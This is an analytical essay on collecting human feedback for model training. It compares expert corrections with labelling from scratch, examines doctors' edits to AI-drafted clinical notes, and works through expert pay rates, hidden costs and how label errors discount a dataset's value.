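In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct a model's errors as well as find them. The model answered questions about images and often described things that weren't there. Annotators replaced the false segments and left the rest of the answer alone. This produced about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each.

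Most words in such a pair are the same, so Yu and colleagues changed DPO to emphasise the rest. They scored each answer as

(1/N) · [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens)],

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the theory of edits.) They set γ to 5. In a 64-token answer with eight corrected tokens, the corrected part then accounts for 42% of the total weight instead of 12.5%.

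The headline 34.8% reduction in hallucinations covers only false statements about objects. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of about 26%. Training on ordinary questions and answers about images, without the corrections, had already lowered it to 65.1%, so the corrections may account for only about half of the improvement. The special weighting made little difference, since standard DPO reached 57.5%, which is three more answers with hallucinations on a test of 146.

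Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as roughly 2,000 rankings did. This favors corrections, but the rankings came from another project, so the images, questions and annotators may have differed too. The researchers also compared the datasets by size, not by how long people worked on them.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model to edit drafts by imitating the human editors in HelpSteer3, it often returned the draft unchanged. They suspect that copying was an easy way to reduce the loss, because human editors keep most of the original words. To discourage copying, they trained the model on comparisons that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the reviewers' comments.

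### Letting the model do the rewriting

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted the parts of an answer they liked or disliked and selected reasons for their choices. The model then rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each two consecutive versions formed a preference pair.

Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they highlighted passages as well as choosing the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose. Highlighting added little time, probably because they had to read a difficult question and two long answers either way. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so two answers yielded about nine extra pairs.

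The resulting model also wrote better answers. Human judges' choices put it 169 Elo points ahead of the model trained on ordinary comparisons, a lead that corresponds to winning about 73% of direct contests. The judges made only 263 comparisons across all the models, and the confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the advantage could be tiny. The advantage doesn't seem to come from having more pairs, because the model did almost as well when the researchers trained it on the same number as the comparison method.

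DPO sometimes failed completely on these step-by-step pairs, so the researchers switched to a related loss designed for similar texts. They acknowledge that a rewrite may not be an improvement, since nobody checks it. The method suits errors that the model can fix once someone points them out. If a radiologist marks "right" as wrong, the model can infer "left", but if they mark the size of a tumour as wrong, it may invent another number.

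CH-Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because they consider human editing mentally demanding and hard to scale. They didn't measure this, so the study can't show whether an editor would have produced better training data in the same time.

### What professional editors add

Some qualities of writing are hard to record with a tick box. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models. The writers agreed on seven kinds of flaw, including clichés and unnecessary explanation. Other experts mostly preferred the edited versions.

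In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers trained reward models on 1,000 such pairs, assuming that the edited version was always better. The best one matched human judgments of writing quality 74% of the time on a new benchmark. General-purpose language models, including some of the strongest reasoning models of the time, did little better than guessing and tended to rate AI writing above human writing.

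A small set of expert edits can therefore teach a model something that general models lack, but the 74% score may be inflated. About a quarter of the benchmark came from the same collection as the training data. Every training pair also compared an AI draft with a human-edited version, so a reward model could score well by detecting signs of AI writing. A further test partly addresses this concern because it used only texts that AI had written and revised. In that test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

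Commissioned edits also reflect the instructions that editors receive. The guidelines for *Beemo* (2024), a collection of machine-written texts with expert edits, recommended changing 20–40% of each text. Editors could skip texts that needed no changes or too many. With such instructions, the size of an edit is a poor measure of a draft's quality.

### Whether everyday edits are free and reliable

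Users of deployed products edit without these instructions. Studies of doctors who use AI to draft clinical notes help test Misra and colleagues' argument that such edits are free and fairly reliable.

The developer gets the edits for free, but making them takes doctors' time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Some doctors may decide that a minor flaw isn't worth fixing.

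Some people edit much more than others. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which had editing data for 960 notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. The averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. If the doctors at the two extremes received the same number of equally long drafts, the heavier editor would supply about 97% of the changed words in their combined data, so a model trained on it would mostly learn that doctor's habits.

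Part of this variation comes from the kind of work doctors do. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, while family doctors changed 8%, perhaps because the drafts suited general practice better. But doctors may also leave a note unchanged because they hardly read it. In the simulation of patient messages, for example, doctors sent many faulty drafts unedited.

Most edits seem to concern substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 patient visits. The most common edits concerned orders such as laboratory tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Edits to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were much less common. This supports the view that doctors take the task seriously, though it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

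Doctors also edit for reasons that have little to do with a draft's accuracy. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that those who face closer scrutiny from insurers and lawyers put more effort into editing. Some clinicians rewrote notes extensively, while others used only the sections they trusted. Edits don't show the errors in sections a doctor never uses.

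*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when doctors replaced parts of an AI draft, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, though the pattern differed between AI products. A model trained on these edits would probably hedge more, which helps if its drafts were overconfident. But if a doctor wrote "possible pneumonia" because of information missing from the model's input, the model may learn to hedge in the wrong places.

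### Filtering edits before training

The most serious problem with everyday edits is probably that they can add information the model never saw. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted only 2,274. In at least half of the notes, they deleted nothing. Some of the additions must have been things the software had missed, but others may have come from examinations or test results that nobody mentioned aloud.

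Jeong and colleagues' estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain such ungrounded additions is uncertain. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80% of them, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. Because only 20 were checked, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded additions that the model missed.

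In their remedy, a language model splits each revision into atomic edits and judges whether the source documents support each one. The program then reverses the unsupported edits and keeps the rest. This prevented most of the harm and preserved much of the benefit of training on edits.

Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from a model trained on raw edits. A model trained on the filtered edits did at least as well as the original for nine. The sample is tiny, but automatic measures on larger test sets were generally consistent with these judgments.

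Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that reflected one doctor's personal taste, such as a preference for bullet points. These edits were harder to identify. The language model's classification matched the experts' majority view for only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. For two of the three models they trained, removing these edits made the summaries better supported but less similar to what doctors had written. Some of the edits removed as personal were probably useful to everyone.

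One doctor's preference for bullet points should influence a personal assistant but not a model that serves thousands of doctors. CIPHER learns mainly from edits that reflect such personal preferences. Developers can therefore keep these edits out of the shared model's training data and still use them to adapt drafts for the doctor who made them.

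## Expert pay and the size of the dataset a budget buys

When doctors edit their own notes, the developer gets the edits for free. Most projects have no such source of corrections and hire experts by the hour, so the hourly rate determines how large a dataset they can afford.

### Advertised rates in late 2026

AI companies find many of their experts through platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake AI. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more to review AI-generated work, show how they approach problems or evaluate a model's responses. The same people can therefore supply both corrections and direct annotation.

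The best-known figures are for unusual specialists. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, recruiters in October 2026 were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. More ordinary postings offer less, such as the $80–90 an hour in AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor opening for someone who knows mineral exploration. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), a page meant to attract applicants, estimates from job listings that expert work pays $75 to $200 or more an hour and entry-level labelling $12–25.

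Rates for the same field differ enormously between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives each platform's median advertised rate on 4 December 2026:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
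| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of this gap exists because the platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the pay of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The listings don't show whether the expensive platforms deliver better labels. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same 50 items to people from two platforms.

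Advertised rates also differ from average pay. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of $110 for October. Even if both figures are right, the average could have risen through a shift towards more expensive specialists, without anyone getting a raise.

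### What the hourly rate leaves out

The platform keeps part of what the developer pays. Sacra, an investment research site, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At that share, the developer pays about $143 to $167 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100.

That margin pays for recruitment, among other things. Mercor's job posting *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)* offers anyone who refers a recruit 20% of the recruit's earnings, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate. For a $100-an-hour expert, the reward reaches its $400 limit after 20 hours of work. A developer who hires directly avoids the margin but has to find and vet experts itself.

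New recruits then need training. Mercor tells applicants to expect two to three hours of onboarding and assessments, but a difficult labelling scheme takes far longer to learn. The Penn Treebank annotators had 21 hours of training, which would cost $2,100 per person at $100 an hour. Somebody also has to write the guidelines and answer questions about them.

Many projects pay a second person to check the first one's work. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) follows Katya, a writer who joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 before review, so $20,000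 buys fewer than 150 tasks.

Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Interruptions like this are hard on workers and waste the money the developer spent training them. Even on projects that continue, most people seem to work part-time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If 30,000 is the number active in a given week, as Sacra reports, the average contractor earns about $930 a week, which is only eight to eleven hours of work at $86 to $110 an hour. A project that needs 200 hours has to keep a few people for many weeks or train a larger group.

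### One budget, two datasets

Suppose a developer has $20,000 and hires radiologists at $100 an hour to decide whether each patient's scans show an effusion. The money pays for 200 hours. If labeling a patient's scans from scratch takes 12 minutes, the developer gets 1,000 labels. If checking and correcting a model's answer takes 5 minutes, the developer gets 2,400.

Hidden costs shrink both datasets. Suppose the guidelines take 20 hours of expert time and ten radiologists each need two and a half hours of onboarding. Suppose also that a second radiologist labels one set in ten from scratch, and that the developer's hiring platform keeps 35% of the fee.

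| Costs included | Labelled from scratch | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling time only | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Plus guidelines and onboarding | 775 | 1,860 |
| Plus a second label for one set in ten | 705 | 1,500 |
| Plus the platform's share | 390 | 820 |

Each dataset shrinks by well over half. The second labels reduce the correction dataset by a larger proportion, because each takes 12 minutes however quickly the first radiologist worked.

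Correction also requires a model that makes decent proposals and a tool for fixing them. If these cost $5,000 to set up, they pay for themselves after about 430 sets, since each correction saves seven minutes, or $11.67. For fewer sets, labelling from scratch is cheaper, though slower.

### Discounting for random errors

The two datasets may also differ in accuracy. Suppose 5% of the labels made from scratch are wrong, compared with 8% of the corrected ones. If the errors are random, a simple formula gives each dataset's number of effective items, which is how many perfectly labelled items would be about as informative.

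Imagine that 60% of one group of patients and 40% of another have an effusion, and a model has to learn this difference of 20 percentage points. If random slips flip 8% of the labels, the labels will show effusions in 58.4% of the first group and 41.6% of the second. The difference has shrunk to 16.8 points, or 84% of its true size. The number of items needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs 1/0.84², or about 1.4, times as many. For an error rate e, each item is worth

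(1 − 2e)²

of a perfect one. The 1,000 labels from scratch are then worth 1,000 × 0.9² = 810 effective items, and the 2,400 corrected ones 2,400 × 0.84², or about 1,690. Correction still comes out ahead, by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.4. Its error rate would have to reach about 21% before the two datasets were worth the same.

This version of the formula works when both answers are fairly common. With a rare finding, random slips do much more damage. If only 2% of patients have an effusion, the 1,000 sets include 20 real cases. A 5% error rate hides one of them and adds 49 false ones, so most of the "effusion" labels are wrong. The value of each item is then

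(1 − 2e)² · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)],

where p is the true share of effusions and q is the share in the labels. For estimating how common effusions are, the dataset made from scratch is worth about 250 effective items and the corrected one about 380. Correction's advantage has fallen to a factor of 1.5. Real experts are more likely to overlook a rare finding than to invent 49 of them, so this is a pessimistic case, but it shows why one discount can't serve every project.

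### Errors that repeat the model's own

The discount assumes that errors cancel out as the dataset grows, but errors left over from the model's proposals don't cancel out because they all skew the data in the same direction.

If 10% of the 2,400 corrected sets show a small effusion, that is 240 sets. The model usually misses small effusions, and the radiologists often accept its answer. If all the remaining errors are of this kind, 192 of the 240 sets (80%) are wrongly labeled "no effusion", even though the overall error rate is still 8%. Spending another $20,000 on the same process would only produce more of the same errors.

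The formula doesn't distinguish labels that are mostly wrong from labels that are mostly right. With an error rate of 80%, 1 − 2e is −0.6. The minus sign means that most of the labels are wrong, but squaring removes it, so the 240 sets still count as 86 effective items.

The 1,000 labels made from scratch would include about 100 small effusions, 95 of them labelled correctly if errors are random. That makes the smaller dataset far better for small effusions, but the corrected dataset is larger and, in this example, has no errors in its other labels. A real project will have both random and repeated errors, so the developer needs a control sample to see which kind dominates before applying any discount.

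### Why a few hundred corrections can be enough

If the model gets 80% of the sets right, the 2,400 reviews produce 480 corrections and 1,920 acceptances. The corrections show the model what it gets wrong, so even a small number can have a large effect. The RLHF-V project got its results from only about 1,400 corrected answers, and the reward model for writing quality was trained on 1,000 professional edits.

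But the experts also have to read the outputs they accept. At 5 minutes per review, each correction costs about $42 when the model is wrong 20% of the time. When the error rate falls to 5%, each correction costs $167 and $20,000 buys only 120 of them, unless checking has become faster or the developer has a good way of choosing which outputs to check.

Training on the corrections alone, without the items the model already gets right, distorts its estimates of how common each finding is. If 10% of patients have an effusion but 60% of the corrections involve one, the model will put the probability of an effusion near 60% for a scan too blurred to read, when it should be near 10%. Mixing 300 such corrections with 1,700 ordinary sets lowers the share of effusions to 17.5%, and weighting the two groups can remove the rest of the distortion.

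Mixing also worked better than training on interventions alone in the box-folding study, though the size of that effect may not carry over to text or images.

### When a new model replaces the old one

Corrections partly reflect the specific mistakes of the model that was corrected. If the next model detects small effusions well but confuses them with scarring, hundreds of corrections for missed small effusions address a problem it doesn't have.

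How much value corrections keep once a newer model replaces the old one depends on how the developer uses them. A corrected report is still a good report, so it can serve as a demonstration for any later model. It loses value faster as part of a preference pair. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, including pairs whose rejected draft contains a mistake that the new model would almost never make. Some of the training then goes toward making an unlikely text even less likely. Robot corrections may also become outdated, because a better policy reaches different states and may never visit the ones in the old recordings.

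Old corrections also make a misleading test set for comparing a new model with the old one. Suppose each model gets 10% of 1,000 scans wrong, their errors are unrelated, and experts correct the old model's 100 errors. On those 100 scans, the new model gets about 90 right and the old model gets none, so the new model looks much better even though the two are equally accurate. Comparing their accuracy requires a random sample of scans, but old corrections can still be used to check whether specific errors have returned.

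Labels made from scratch on random items avoid most of these problems, because neither the choice of items nor the answers depended on a model. They stay useful after the model is replaced, which may justify their higher price per label for a developer who expects to replace it every few months. A corrected dataset keeps some of this value if the developer also saves the drafts that experts accepted and records which model wrote each draft.

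### Dividing the work by price

The same amount of expert time can produce a larger dataset if cheaper workers or models handle the easy items. Beck (2025) studied two such arrangements in *Improving Annotation Quality*. One project compared the cost and quality of human and automated annotators on satellite images. It found that costs could be cut considerably without losing quality, particularly when the workflow used the language model's reports of uncertainty. In the other, a language model extracted greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, and non-experts decided whether its answers were right. This substantially reduced the need for specialists, even though the task was highly technical.

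If a non-expert at $20 an hour checks every set for 5 minutes and passes one in five to a radiologist, who also takes 5 minutes, the average cost per set falls from $8.33 to $3.33. A budget of $20,000 then covers 6,000 sets instead of 2,400.

The weak point is that no expert sees the other four-fifths. In Beck's later experiment with emissions tables, crowdworkers missed most of the errors that involved the annotation rules, and people who don't know a rule won't know when to ask for help with it. As an audit, a radiologist could label a random 2% of the accepted sets from scratch. This would add about 32 cents per set, and the budget would still cover nearly 5,500 sets.

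### What annotators learn on the job

Annotators' work changes with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people as they labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents.

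Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The average time per dialogue fell 11%, from 6.56 minutes in the first week to 5.86 in the last. Annotators may have been faster partly because they remembered the dialogues, but they also got steadily faster on the new ones in between. At $100 an hour, the time saved is worth about $1.17 per dialogue, and the developer loses that saving whenever an experienced annotator leaves.

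The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for larger groups and gives credit for partly matching sets of labels.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with each other, first week | 0.383 | 0.290 |
| Agreement with each other, last week | 0.405 | 0.286 |
| Agreement with their own earlier labels | 0.514 | 0.394 |

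Experts agreed with each other more than non-experts did at the start, and they seem to have converged slightly, while non-experts did not. By the end, experts also listed more possible consequences per dialogue (3.27, up from 2.28), while the number barely changed for non-experts. But even experts often disagreed with what they had written three weeks earlier.

Models also did slightly better with labels from the last week than with earlier ones. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 was given 30 labelled dialogues as examples, and its answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how much they overlapped with the correct techniques. It averaged 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. A smaller model, which was fine-tuned on the labels, gained even less, going from 0.268 to 0.275. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these gains as a sign that the later labels were of higher quality.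 But the "correct" techniques came from the same annotators' work in the middle two weeks. By then the annotators had formed habits that they probably kept until the end, so the later labels may simply have been more consistent with the test labels.

People felt more competent and confident at the end, but their NASA-TLX workload scores rose by about a fifth, and they rated their own performance lower. The researchers suggest that learning had made people more aware of their mistakes. Four weeks of repetitive work could also have tired them out.

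In another of Beck's studies, people became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as the task went on, with no sign that they were getting more accurate. A developer can guard against both this drift and practice effects by shuffling the items, so that no category falls mainly at the start or end, and by repeating some early items later. If an expert's later answers are better, the first batch may be worth relabelling.

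### A few experts or many non-experts

A developer can hire five non-experts at $20 an hour for the price of one expert at $100, and take a majority vote. If each non-expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Few experts would do much better, so the five non-experts are the better choice for tasks like spotting a dog in a photograph.

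Majority voting lowers accuracy when most non-experts lack the same piece of knowledge. Crowdworkers had only a 31% chance of getting an item right when the error involved the annotation rules. At that rate, a majority of five is right 18% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. On such items, one expert who is right 70% of the time is more accurate than a vote among any number of non-experts.

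The most useful test is whether a typical non-expert gets an item right more often than wrong. Overall accuracy can hide failures on the small share of items that need special knowledge. A developer can have an expert label a few hundred items, compare the non-experts' answers with the expert's for each kind of item, and pay for expert time only on the kinds where the non-expert majority fails.

Voting also requires annotators' errors to be independent, which is unlikely when everyone sees the same suggestions, so adding annotators protects less against errors in correction than in direct annotation. Voting works only for answers that people can count, and can't combine five mediocre X-ray reports into a good one. The case for using experts is therefore stronger for demonstrations and substantial edits than for labels.

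Subjective questions may have no expert answer. Markiewicz and colleagues included adolescents because the dialogues were about influencing people their age. Two psychologists might agree more often than two teenagers and still misjudge what a teenager would find persuasive.
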